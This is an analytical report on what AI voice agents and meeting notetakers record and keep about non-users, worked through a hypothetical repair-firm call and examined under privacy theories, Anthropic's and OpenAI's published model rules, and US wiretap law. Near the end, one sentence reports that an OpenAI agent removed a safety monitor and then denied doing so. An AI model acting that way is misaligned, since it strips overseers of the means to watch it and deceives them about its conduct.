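# What AI agents may remember and keep about people who are not their users

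## Who non-users are and where their words go

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that holds or listens to a conversation and can store or act on what it hears. Businesses use agents to answer their phones, individuals send them to make calls, and office workers let them sit in on meetings and write the notes. In each case, someone signed up for the tool and accepted the provider's terms. The agent also takes in the words of non-users, people who did neither, such as the caller, the receptionist who picks up, or the colleague across the table. Copies of what they said can last for months or years in places they cannot see. What anyone owes them as a result is an open question in law, engineering and ethics.

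### The parties

The *deployer* is the business or person on whose behalf the agent runs, such as a dental practice with an automated receptionist. The *vendor* builds or hosts the agent and may receive the conversation on its servers. The *account holder* is the person who signed up for the tool and accepted its terms, and the *principal* is someone whose instructions and interests the agent should serve. One person can be deployer, account holder and principal at once, such as someone who has a phone assistant book a restaurant table. In a company, these roles may be split, as when an office manager opens the account for an agent that serves the whole firm.

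A *non-user* is someone who talks with the agent, or ends up in its recording, without having accepted any terms for it. A customer of the deployer can still be a non-user. For example, a woman who calls her bank and reaches an agent has accepted the bank's terms for a current account, perhaps years ago, but she is a non-user of the agent unless those terms cover it.

### Three situations

The largest published numbers come from business phone lines. Retell AI, a vendor of voice agents for call centres, handled 30 million calls a month in early 2026 and more than 100 million a month by September, for over 4,000 businesses, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI has an interest in the figure because it supplies most of the language models involved, and the count presumably includes calls the agents place as well as calls they answer. Smaller businesses can now buy the same kind of service. Hale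 (2026), in *Zoom will let you add a fully AI receptionist at work*, reported in July that Zoom had opened its AI receptionist to companies on any phone system. Voice agents from Fireflies, which makes meeting notetakers, had handled over 40,000 conversations across 2,100 organisations by September, according to The Datatech Times' *Fireflies.ai Voice Agents log 40,000 calls across 2,100 firms* (2026). That is about 19 conversations per organisation, which looks more like trial than routine use.

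An agent can also place the call for its principal. In 2018 Google introduced Duplex, a system that phones local businesses in a natural voice, and it has now built Duplex into the Gemini app, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. In a Google executive's example, retold in Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini called the two nearest car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and entered it in the executive's calendar, all in under five minutes. It disclosed at the start that it was an AI. The executive is the principal, and whoever picked up at the dealership is the non-user. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, puts the app's monthly users at more than 1 billion, but the calling feature works only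 in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Far fewer people can therefore use it, and the user count doesn't measure how many calls they make.

The agent usually says nothing in meetings. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) describes notetakers that record, transcribe and summarise, and can deliver a recap and a to-do list seconds after the meeting ends. A notetaker may appear as an extra attendee or a pop-up message, but some meeting software does not make its presence clear, and a participant can bring a separate recording device without anyone else knowing.

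Two surveys give an idea of how common AI notetakers are. Fortune's *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings, get promoted faster* (2025) covers one in which 19% of full-time workers used AI to generate meeting notes. A law firm commissioned the other, a survey of 500 employed American adults, in July 2026. According to WorkClaw, a vendor's blog, 33.4% had been in a work meeting with an AI notetaker, and another 22.4% did not know whether one had ever recorded them. Of the 167 people who had been in such a meeting, 34.7% said that someone always asked their permission first. The respondents were an online panel that answered on a single day, according to KEYT, so the decimals deserve little trust. The two surveys also differ in sample and date. Still, one would expect more people to have encountered a notetaker than to run one, since a single account holder can record a whole room.

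*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) distinguishes agents that converse from agents that overhear, which follow a conversation among people without joining it. It classes AI notetakers as overhearing agents, along with wearable devices that summarise their owner's whole day. A non-user on the phone with an agent can object to it, ask it something or hang up, but a non-user in a meeting with a notetaker may have no way to address it and may not know it is there.

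### Ana's call

In a hypothetical example, a repair firm arranges its visits using a voice agent that runs on a vendor's servers. Ana rents a flat, and her landlord has ordered a repair and given the firm her number. The agent phones her to arrange a time. During the six-minute call, Ana gives a time and the code for the front door, and mentions that she is pregnant and that her neighbour is away. She then asks the agent not to write down the last part.

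The repair firm is the deployer and principal, and the employee who opened the account with the vendor is the account holder. Ana is a non-user. The landlord is the firm's customer and started the process, but never signed up for the agent either. The neighbour was not on the call, but the agent now has a fact about them.

The firm needs the time Ana gave, but nobody needs it after the visit. The firm also needs the door code, but the wrong person could use it to get in until somebody changes it. Her pregnancy is health information that the firm doesn't need for the repair. A burglar who learned of the neighbour's absence would know which flat is empty. Ana's request is vague, as requests in conversation tend to be. "The last part" certainly covers the neighbour and may cover the pregnancy. A human dispatcher would probably stop taking notes or ask which part she meant. This report places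 Ana in California or in the EU, depending on which law it is discussing.

### From audio to deletion

Retell's platform, as OpenAI describes it, shows the route such a call can take. Retell's software runs the audio models during the call, keeps track of the conversation and manages when the agent speaks. A language model receives the deployer's instructions and the conversation so far, and produces the next reply or a request to use a tool, such as a booking system. Retell carries out that request in the deployer's systems and can write the outcome to the caller's customer record in the deployer's customer relationship management (CRM) database. If the call needs a human, the agent briefs a member of staff before connecting the caller. After the call, another model extracts outcomes and other data from the transcript. At Pine Park Health, a healthcare provider, the agents enter outcomes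 in patients' medical charts. Two other companies have usually processed what the caller said before an employee of the deployer reads about the call.

Most of the earlier overhearing systems that Zhu and Callison-Burch surveyed turn speech into text before a language model receives it. If the repair firm's agent works the same way, the model can interpret Ana's "don't write that down" only after other software has transcribed what she said. If the agent answers "of course", it can keep that promise at best for later copies.

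For a set-up of this kind, the copies and the people who can reach them would look roughly as follows.

| Copy | What it holds of Ana's call | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | All six minutes, with her voice | The vendor; the repair firm, if the vendor offers recordings |
| Transcript | Every sentence, including her request | The vendor, the supplier of its language model, the firm |
| Summary | Whatever the model selects: surely the time, possibly the pregnancy | The firm's staff, the vendor |
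| Customer record | Time and door code, perhaps with the summary attached | Anyone at the firm with access to the database; the landlord, if the firm passes it on |
| Agent memory (facts or summaries that the agent retrieves in later conversations) | Possibly "pregnant" or "neighbour away" | The agent on its next call, and through it the person it is then talking to |
| Training data | Audio or transcript, if the contract and settings allow it | The vendor or its model supplier |

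Ana has no login for any of these. She would have to ask for access, but she would first need to find out whom to ask, because she knows at most the name of the repair firm.

A notetaker can also use the audio to compute a voiceprint of Ana, a numerical profile of her voice that can identify her again. Many notetakers do this for each speaker, and ABC News reports worries that vendors do so without consent. According to the same report, some companies resell data from their notetaking tools or train models on confidential transcripts. Google, by contrast, does not use the data for training or evaluation when a subscriber to its phone service has an AI take notes on a call. A non-user cannot tell from the conversation how the vendor will use the data.

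Google's products also give the account holder control over these records. Only the person who starts the AI notes can access the recording, transcript and summary, and that person can forward the summary by email. In Google's Phone app, the account holder can look up call notes months later or delete the recording, transcript and summary together, according to Google's *Use Call Notes in Phone app*.

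How long a copy lasts can depend on the user. Hold for Me, a feature that waits on hold in the user's place, deletes audio and transcripts from the phone after 48 hours. If the user chooses to share them, Google keeps them on its servers for 180 days and people may review them to improve its machine learning, according to Google's *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure*. Google's *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private* gives a limit of two years for shared recordings from Take a Message, which answers missed or declined calls. The caller may hear a disclosure, but the person who received the message decides whether to share it. Google stores the shared data without identifiers, which protects the account holder better than the caller. The caller may well have said a name and phone number aloud, and these stay in the recording unless someone edits them out.

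When an agent phones a business, the business does get a control of its own. Google says it monitors and records the calls that customers start from Search or Maps for quality assurance. When the customer is asking about price or stock, it also sends them the business's answers by email or text. A business can opt out in its settings, or an employee can tell the agent to stop calling. As Google describes it, the opt-out applies to future calls, not to existing recordings. The setting also belongs to the business rather than to the employee whose voice was recorded.

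### Why assistants have one user

People like Ana are overlooked mostly because assistants are designed around one user, not because anyone decided to disregard them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the single-user assumption and traces how deeply it is built in. Conversational systems have long been modelled on one person talking to one machine, and current assistants largely inherit that model. The standard chat format puts all human input under a single role, "user". Training then teaches the model to respond well to that user, and the feedback is usually combined into one score that doesn't separately record what a second person wants. Memory, permissions and connected accounts also have one owner.

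Ana's sentences presumably go into the slot for the user, since there is no other slot for them. But she doesn't get the settings page a user normally has, or a history she can scroll through and delete. The mismatch is different in a meeting, where what eight people say goes into one person's account.

Chen and colleagues searched for research from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 58 studies in which an assistant designed around one user came to involve other people. From these they drew 118 "risk instances", each the smallest traceable case in which involving another person led to an identifiable risk. They sorted the people involved by role, making 123 assignments. Of these, 56 were co-users of the same assistant, and 41, a third, were recipients or interlocutors, people who communicated with a primary user through the assistant's messages or actions. Another 23 were involved only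 indirectly, most of them because a microphone or camera picked them up. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks, had only proposed one for 70, and had offered none for the other 16.

This literature is young. Thirty of the 58 studies are preprints, 38 date from 2026, and the paper warns against reading the counts as a measure of how often such harms occur. The counts do support the more modest claim that people affected by someone else's assistant are a regular part of the problem and that few of the remedies exist yet.

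The review uses "non-user" more narrowly than this report does. For Chen and colleagues, a non-user does not operate the assistant directly and becomes involved through stored information, sensing, or exposure to what the assistant does. Ana, who talks with the agent for six minutes, would most naturally fall among the 41 recipients and interlocutors, whose involvement they class as direct. Her neighbour would be the non-user. In this report, a person who talked with the agent, or whom it recorded, is a non-user if they did not accept terms for it, so Ana is a non-user. The 41 cannot serve as a count of non-users in this sense, because some of those recipients may hold accounts of their own. The review's distinction still reflects a real difference, because Ana could ask the agent to leave something out, while her neighbour could not, not knowing that the call took place.

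## Why an agent might owe anything to someone who never agreed

Ana has no contract with the repair firm's vendor. The vendor's terms bind the employee who opened the account, and they don't explain why anyone should refrain from keeping what Ana said. If the firm, the vendor or the agent owes her anything, it must be for another reason. Philosophers, legal scholars and AI developers have proposed several, and the record of the six-minute call would be quite different depending on which one applied.

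### What a listener with a notebook may keep

A human dispatcher who phoned Ana could have remembered everything and written down whatever seemed useful. Noting her pregnancy would have been tactless, but few people would think the dispatcher wronged her by remembering it. On the most permissive view, an agent may keep whatever a human dispatcher could.

Two cases from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 essay *The Right to Privacy* help test the comparison. In the first, a couple shout at each other beside an open window, and a passer-by stops to listen. Thomson thinks this is bad manners at worst. In the second, the couple quarrel quietly behind closed windows, and someone across the street trains an amplifier on the house. Thomson thinks this listener violates a right. Ana seems more like the couple at the open window, because she spoke freely to whoever was on the line. But the equipment makes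 a moral difference in Thomson's example, and an agent's equipment is much more powerful than a notebook.

An agent's records don't fade unless someone arranges for them to. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, contrast a perfect archive reaching back decades with a human assistant whose recall weakens over time. They point out that the longer a memory lasts, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or steal it. They are writing about the agent's own user, who gets convenience in return for the risk, whereas a non-user such as Ana bears the risk and gets very little of the convenience.

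The number of conversations an agent records and how easily they can be searched probably matter more than its ability to remember. Someone would need days to read through a dispatcher's notebook and find every tenant who mentioned an absent neighbour. An agent can make thousands of calls, and anyone with access to the transcripts can run the same search in seconds. That search could turn remarks that are only gossip individually into a list of two hundred empty flats with addresses, which would be worth money to a burglar.

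The notebook also stays at the firm, whereas Ana's words can reach the vendor and the supplier of its language model while she is still talking. If a human dispatcher relayed every sentence to two outside companies, most people would expect to be told beforehand.

Stored conversations can be used to build a chat system that imitates a person, a use that paper records never had. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built such a system on ten years of one author's personal messages. They then had 20 of the author's friends and colleagues chat with two unnamed partners and pick the real person. Participants picked the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the author in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance, so the study can't establish how good such imitations are.

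A defender of the notebook view could answer that the machine is in one respect more discreet than a human listener, because no person hears what is said. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, distinguish weak access, the acquisition of someone's personal information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. Some philosophers hold that only observation by another human affects what is intrinsically valuable about privacy. Kevin Macnish, whom they cite, goes further and argues that recording by a camera doesn't count as access at all. On that account, nobody learns of Ana's pregnancy until an employee opens the summary.

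However, weak access can do damage even if no human reads the information. Register and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses personal information to refuse someone a job or a mortgage. Anyone who later obtains the stored copy could also gain strong access. Register and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may tell conversational systems more than they would tell another human. If so, the agent receives more information than the dispatcher would have.

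A better defence is to give the agent the notebook's limits, so that its records expire, can't be searched across callers and aren't copied outside the firm. Frazier and Joseph discuss a rolling expiry date of this kind and note its drawback, that it deletes context someone may later need. Such an agent would treat Ana about as well as a decent dispatcher would. But its record-keeping would then be acceptable because of the limits, and they need a justification beyond "a human could have done it".

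### Nothing without the speaker's consent

At the other extreme, the agent may keep nothing unless the speaker agrees. This rule draws on a tradition, going back to Alan Westin's work in the 1960s, that treats privacy as control over information about oneself. Register and colleagues explain that such control is valuable because it is part of running one's own life, and because it lets people decide how others see them and so what kinds of relationship they can have. Ana may be happy for her sister, but not her landlord, to know about the pregnancy. Under the consent rule, her request settles whether the agent may keep "the last part", and giving a time for the visit presumably counts as agreeing that the firm may write it down.

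Requiring consent would also forbid many ordinary records. It would rule out a plumber's note, made without asking the tenant, that says "tenant home after four, buzzer broken", and a diary a tenant keeps of her landlord's threats without asking the landlord. The plumber and the tenant have their own claim to remember, since what happened was part of their lives too. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made this objection to privacy law in general in his 2000 article *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*. He argued that a right to control what others communicate about me is a right to have the government stop them from speaking about me.

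That objection is strong when the listener is a person with something to say, but weaker for the repair firm. The firm may want proof that Ana agreed to Tuesday at four, for good business reasons, but no one there took part in the conversation, so no one there has a memory of it to protect. Volokh also accepts restrictions that people take on by contract. An agent's "of course" on the phone falls short of a contract, but it gives even Volokh, a critic of privacy rights, some reason to hold the firm to what its agent told Ana.

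Two practical problems remain. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that asks after every exchange which facts to store, for how long and for what purpose. They expect users to tire of it and either give up on the tool or, as with cookie banners, agree to everything. Ana, who did not choose the tool, would have even less patience. Forgetting on request can also hurt someone. In another example, an agent orders lunch with peanut sauce for a user who had told it months earlier to forget a peanut allergy. A repair firm would face a similar risk if a caller mentioned a smell of gas and then asked the agent to leave it out.

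The neighbour's case is harder. If only the speaker's consent counts, Ana could have authorised a permanent record of the neighbour's absence, and the neighbour would have no grounds for complaint. But requiring consent from everyone mentioned would mean the firm had to phone the neighbour to ask whether it may record the absence.

A narrower rule avoids most of this by requiring consent only when the firm keeps more than the purpose of the conversation needs. The plumber can keep the note and the firm can keep the appointment, but the firm would need Ana's agreement to build a profile of her or put her information in a training set. The rule depends on some account of which uses belong to a conversation, and consent can't provide one, because those are the uses that don't require consent.

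### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, holds that privacy is kept when information flows by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender may pass it to the recipient). Register and colleagues use the example of a doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's health. The doctor could share the same information when referring the patient to a specialist, but the stranger is the wrong recipient and telling them breaks medical confidentiality.

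In Ana's call the sender is Ana throughout. The other parameters differ from fact to fact.

| What Ana said | Subject | Type | Recipient she could expect | Transmission principle | A flow that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the visit | Ana | Schedule | The firm's office and the repairer | For arranging this repair | Selling it as a clue to when she is at home |
| Door code | Nobody in particular | Security | The repairer who comes | In confidence, until the job is done | Leaving it in the customer record for all staff |
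| Pregnancy | Ana | Health | Whoever she is talking to | A passing remark, possibly off the record | Sending it to the landlord in the job report |
| Neighbour away | The neighbour | Whereabouts | Whoever she is talking to | Off the record, at Ana's request | Any written copy that outlasts the call |

The theory easily covers the time of the visit. The door code is harder to fit, because the theory is built for information about someone, and a code isn't about anyone, though it protects every household behind the door. The norm is still fairly clear, since tradespeople are expected to guard keys and return them.

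Whether the agent should pass on Ana's pregnancy depends mostly on who would receive the information. The landlord ordered the repair, so the firm would normally report to the landlord that the work is finished. But if that report includes the call summary, the landlord also learns that the flat will soon have another occupant, which Ana may have reasons to announce herself. If the job involved strong solvents, the repairer would have good reason to know about the pregnancy, and Ana might have mentioned it for that reason. An agent that removed all medical information would wrongly withhold it from the repairer.

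The neighbour presumably told Ana about the absence so that she would water the plants or keep an eye on the door. Ana arguably went a little beyond that understanding when she mentioned it to a stranger, and her request not to write it down was an attempt to put that right. Such a request is a familiar way to set, mid-conversation, the transmission principle (the terms on which information is shared). A person who agreed and then kept writing would break a norm, even though nobody would expect them to forget what they had heard.

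Critics of the theory ask where the norms come from. If they come from existing practice, there may be none yet for an agent that phones tenants, and companies can create them through their own practices. If every repair firm records its calls and keeps the recordings for five years, tenants will come to expect it, and the flow of information will look appropriate. Customs can also be bad from the start.

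Nissenbaum's answer is a second step, which she calls the augmented decision heuristic. As Register and colleagues describe it, one first identifies where a new flow of information departs from the norms of the setting, then assesses how the departure affects the setting's purposes, individuals' interests, and wider social and political ends. Suppose the firm keeps the door code for a month in case the repair fails. That departs from the norm of returning keys when the job is done, but it serves the purpose of the visit, and deleting the code on a set date would limit the danger. If the agent remembers the pregnancy so that it can open the next call with a friendly question about the baby, that does not help with the plumbing.

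The second step is an ordinary weighing of interests, and two reasonable people can reach different answers. But they will at least be disagreeing about a specific flow of information, such as the summary that goes to the landlord, which is easier to resolve than whether "the data" are private.

### When one person's choice exposes another

Because an office manager at the repair firm opened an account, a vendor has a fact about the neighbour of a customer's tenant. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Karen Levy call this a privacy dependency, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what others decide and disclose. Their 2020 article *Privacy Dependencies* distinguishes three bases for it. In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about someone through her relationships, as the vendor learned about the neighbour through Ana. In a similarity-based dependency, an observer infers something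 about someone from others who resemble her. After enough calls in which tenants mention a pregnancy, a model might guess that another tenant is pregnant from the way she talks about her week, though she never mentioned it. In a difference-based dependency, what some people reveal makes others stand out. If nearly every caller accepts recording, one who objects can look as if she has something to hide.

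Commercial assistants now connect to their users' message archives. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the strongest public objection to one such release was on behalf of the users' conversation partners, who had never agreed to it. Frazier and Joseph add that an agent may infer something false about a person from conversations with other people, and that the person would have no obvious way to find out what it had logged.

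In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen draws a political conclusion from facts of this kind. She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the horizontal relations among people whom the data make comparable. She argues that most privacy law deals with the vertical relation, by giving the individual more control or a share of the money. Neither remedy addresses the horizontal relations, since Ana could consent and be paid, and her data could still help train a model that makes guesses about the next tenant. Viljoen therefore wants collective, democratic decisions about which uses of data are legitimate.

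Does a vendor treat Ana unfairly if it profits from her speech without ever harming her? If the vendor removes every identifying detail from the recording, uses it to improve its speech recognition, and leaves no way to trace the result to her, she has lost nothing. People also routinely learn from one another's talk for free. A dispatcher gets better at the job by taking calls and brings that skill to the next employer without owing the callers a share of the wages.

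On the other hand, the vendor's customers get a service in return for what they supply, whereas Ana gets only a repair appointment that a human could have arranged. In a call like hers, the non-user may provide half the words or more. The complaint still seems weak if it is about money, because six minutes of speech are worth almost nothing on their own and Ana made no special effort to produce them. It is stronger for a receptionist who answers such calls all day, since talking is her job and the recordings could help build her replacement, but that case is no longer harmless. Viljoen's argument suggests a more convincing complaint for Ana, which is that people in her position supply the material for systems that will affect others like them, yet have no say in what is built.

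Without limits, the relational view would make ordinary speech impossible, because nearly everything a person says about her own life concerns other people too. A tenant, for example, has to be able to report that water is coming through the ceiling from the flat above. The best reply is that a dependency need not give anyone a veto over what others say. The burden can fall on those who collect information at scale, who can discard what they don't need, and Ana can go on chatting about her neighbour. It is much harder to say who would make the collective decisions. Employees in a meeting may have a works council or a union to speak for them, but no such body represents the people a repair firm phones.

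### A loyal agent with limits

Human professionals often deal with people they don't serve. A lawyer, for example, works for the client but still may not lie to the other side. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of limit a side constraint, meaning that it restricts how someone may pursue a goal rather than adding another goal to weigh against the rest. On this view, the agent on Ana's call works for the repair firm and need not promote her interests, but it may not deceive or endanger her on the firm's behalf. This position comes closest to what AI developers have published about their own models.

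The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Claude is to treat instructions from anyone else as information, not orders, but still show that person decency and care. Anthropic also wants Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

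OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers (the businesses that build on its models) and from users. An October 2026 edition reorganises the Spec around five values. One is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of "those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the revision to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A tenant's request that an agent not write something down is very likely one of those situations.

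The new edition has an example close to Ana's. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants its models to respect contextual integrity when they draw on memory. In the example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. The same reasoning would keep Ana's pregnancy out of an email to her landlord. But the woman in the example is the user, and the rule protects her from a mistake by her own assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases. This one seems to fit the complaint, since it doesn't address what a model should do when the pregnant woman is not the user and the user wants a full report.

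Another of the new rules applies to Ana more directly. According to KIberblick, the model must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows this is true. An agent that followed the rule could not assure Ana that no record exists, but it could tell her that it will leave the remark out of its notes and that the recording may still contain it.

Earlier wording in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detail on how the model should treat outsiders. The model should use third parties' preferences to help interpret its instructions, and prefer ways of working that disrupt users and "non-users" as little as possible. A separate privacy rule bars it from answering requests for private information about people, with an exception for material that the user provides. If a user asks it to turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, the model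 should comply, because the user already has the data and the added risk is small. It should also assume that the user had the right to share the data. By the same reasoning, if an employee of the repair firm pasted in the transcript of Ana's call and asked for a summary, the model could include everything she said.

The 2025 edition also limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions and bars it from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. So it could decline to help a burglar but could not decide on its own to warn the neighbour.

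According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 changes put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information in the rules at the top of the hierarchy, which neither developers nor users can override. But OpenAI has moved the principle on controlling side effects, which is where the 2025 edition mentioned non-users, from that level to one that a user can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although it makes no practical difference according to the output of an AI model he consulted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can change. The exposure rule also gives Ana limited help if the firm only keeps her remarks in its own database, because keeping them there exposes nothing until somebody looks at them.

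Ana's words probably reach the model labelled "user", and how much her request counts may depend on that technicality. If the model accepts the label, it should treat "don't write that down" as an instruction and comply unless the firm has told it otherwise. If it works out that she is merely the person it was told to phone, it need only take her request into account. Anthropic also sorts people by their role in a conversation. It would be odd if what the agent owed Ana depended on how an engineer at the vendor had labelled her side of the call.

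The main weakness of the loyalty view is that its constraints rule out too little. They forbid the agent to lie to Ana or give her door code to a burglar. But the agent could quietly keep everything she said for years without lying to her or, in most cases, harming her, and a firm may well prefer that it did. One could add a requirement that the agent keep no more than its task needs, but that is already the norm of contextual integrity.

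Making Ana a second principal is another option, but research on serving several people at once suggests that this creates problems of its own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a 2020 paper by Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues, studies a machine that acts for several people with different preferences and has to learn these from their behaviour. Known impossibility results about voting apply to such a machine, and people can gain by misrepresenting what they want. A landlord and a tenant who both instructed the repair agent would therefore have reason to exaggerate. However, the paper deals with formal games among principals and does not cover someone in Ana's position, who takes part in the conversation but is not served by the agent.

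Agents also do not always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the new edition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A non-user who relies on an agent's good character therefore relies on training that its developer calls incomplete.

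### Who bears the duty

Saying that "the agent" owes Ana something treats several parties as one. Register and colleagues avoid this problem by speaking only of what *diminishes* privacy. They point out that a violation presupposes a right and a moral agent who breaches it, and they leave open whether AI systems are moral agents. Their approach is a sensible way to describe what happened to Ana, but somebody still has to address it.

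The deployer, here the repair firm, bears most of the responsibility for the call. It chose to phone tenants with an agent, and it decides what the agent asks, which fields the customer record contains and whether the landlord sees the summary. It is also the only party whose name Ana knows. The vendor has no relationship with her, yet it may have more copies of what she said than the firm does. The vendor also sets the defaults, writes the contract that permits or forbids training, and decides whether a customer can delete one sentence from a transcript or only the whole file. Some duties therefore have to fall on the vendor directly, because the firm cannot erase data unless the vendor gives it a way to do so.

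The account holder's share of the responsibility varies. An employee who set up the agent on a manager's orders can probably do little more than choose sensible settings and be careful about forwarding summaries. Someone who brings a personal notetaker to a meeting has made the decision alone and could have asked the others first.

What the agent itself owes depends on whether it can have duties. If it can't, "the agent should not write it down" is shorthand for how people, including the developer of the underlying model, should build and instruct it. If some future agent can, its duties would add to the firm's, not replace them, just as an employer remains answerable when a human dispatcher breaks a promise to a tenant.

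The same goes for the agent's "of course". The firm chose to have the agent speak for it, so the promise is the firm's, whatever the agent is. Whether the firm can keep it depends on the vendor's systems. Before the agent takes any calls, the firm therefore has a duty to find out what those systems can leave out or delete, and not to deploy an agent that offers more than they can do.

### Where the views part over Ana's call

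All five positions allow the firm to note the time of the visit. They disagree first about Ana's request. On the notebook view, it is an appeal to good manners. On the consent view, it is decisive, and since "the last part" is ambiguous, the agent should also leave out the pregnancy or ask what she meant. Under contextual integrity, the request changes the terms on which she spoke, so the agent may use the remark during the call but not write it down. A loyal agent may weigh the request against the firm's wishes unless it told Ana yes, in which case honesty requires it to do as she asked.

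The views differ again on the neighbour. If Ana had made no request, the notebook view would allow the agent to keep the record, and a loyal agent might also keep it if its notes were secure. Under a rule based on the speaker's consent, Ana could have approved the record on her own. Contextual integrity and the relational view give the neighbour a claim that doesn't depend on anything Ana said.

The dispute over the door code is about whether the agent should keep it after the visit. A loyal agent has a reason to keep it for the firm's next repair, until the danger to the residents outweighs the convenience. A defender of contextual integrity would want the agent to delete the code when the job is done, and a defender of the consent rule would want it to ask Ana whether it may keep it.

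The views disagree most about whether the vendor may use the recording for training, even with Ana's name removed. Under the consent view, it may not do so without her agreement. Under contextual integrity, training gives the recording a new recipient and a new purpose, which the vendor would have to justify. Under the relational view, neither her agreement nor the removal of her name settles the matter, because the resulting model will affect other tenants. The loyalty view offers the least guidance here, because it covers how the agent treats Ana on the firm's behalf, and the vendor trains the model for itself.

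## When listening counts as wiretapping

In the United States, people who object to an agent on the line mostly sue under wiretap law. Legislators wrote it decades before the technology existed, to stop people from tapping telephone wires, so it focuses on the moment a conversation is captured, who was listening, and which participants had agreed. For Ana, much depends on whether the vendor whose software phoned her counts as a separate listener.

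Most decisions so far are rulings on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the lawsuit may continue. So a ruling that a vendor is a third party means it would be one if the allegations were true.

### The federal Wiretap Act

The Act allows people to sue anyone who intentionally intercepts their calls or procures someone else to do it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026). In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, defined interception as acquiring a communication at the same time as its transmission. Under that definition, someone who obtains a recording a week later has not intercepted the call. That defence doesn't apply to a voice agent,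 because it has to process what the caller says during the call to reply.

Under the one-party consent rule, however, a participant in a call may intercept it or let someone else do so. If the repair firm counts as a participant in its agent's call, it can let the vendor listen without asking Ana.

Consent is no defence if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). A firm that recorded tenants to sell burglars a list of empty flats could not rely on its own consent. It is less clear whether the recording itself can count as the crime or tort. A lawsuit against the notetaker Granola is based on the claim that it can, because recording without everyone's agreement breaks California law, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). If courts accept this, one-party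 consent will protect almost no one who records in states with a stricter rule.

A federal court in Washington State took a narrower view in March 2026, in *Nichols v. PeaceHealth*. The plaintiff alleged that a healthcare company's website sent patients' information to a third party for targeted advertising. The court required the plaintiff to plausibly allege that the company had intercepted communications specifically to commit a separate wrong (Inside Class Actions, 2026). Other courts consider only whether the act was criminal or tortious, whatever its purpose, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Online Wiretap Claims to Get Fresh Eye in 1st Cir. Privacy Clash* (2026). In April, a case on this question was before the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England.

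Another exception protects phone companies and similar providers. Under the Act, interception requires a device, and a device doesn't count if a provider of a communication service uses it in the ordinary course of its business. According to the Illinois court, some judges require the interception to be connected to the provider's ability to supply its service, while others accept any legitimate business purpose.

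### California's all-party rule

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) of 1967 requires the consent of everyone in the conversation. Without that consent, section 631 forbids tapping a phone line, or reading or trying to learn the contents of a communication in transit. It also forbids using information obtained in these ways, or helping someone else do any of this.

Section 632 forbids recording a confidential communication, or eavesdropping on it with an electronic device, unless all parties consent. A conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 632.7 covers recordings of calls on cellular and cordless phones, and plaintiffs suing under it do not have to show confidentiality, as Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) point out in *The Wave Continues to Build*. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the California Supreme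 Court held that section 632.7 applies to participants in a call as well as to outsiders. A repair firm that secretly recorded a call with a tenant on her mobile phone could therefore break the law even if no outside vendor was involved.

Plaintiffs can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, according to Privacy World (2025). Few people would hire a lawyer over one call, but a class action can combine thousands of calls. A thousand unlawful calls at $5,000 each would cost $5 million.

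### A participant who records and a stranger who listens

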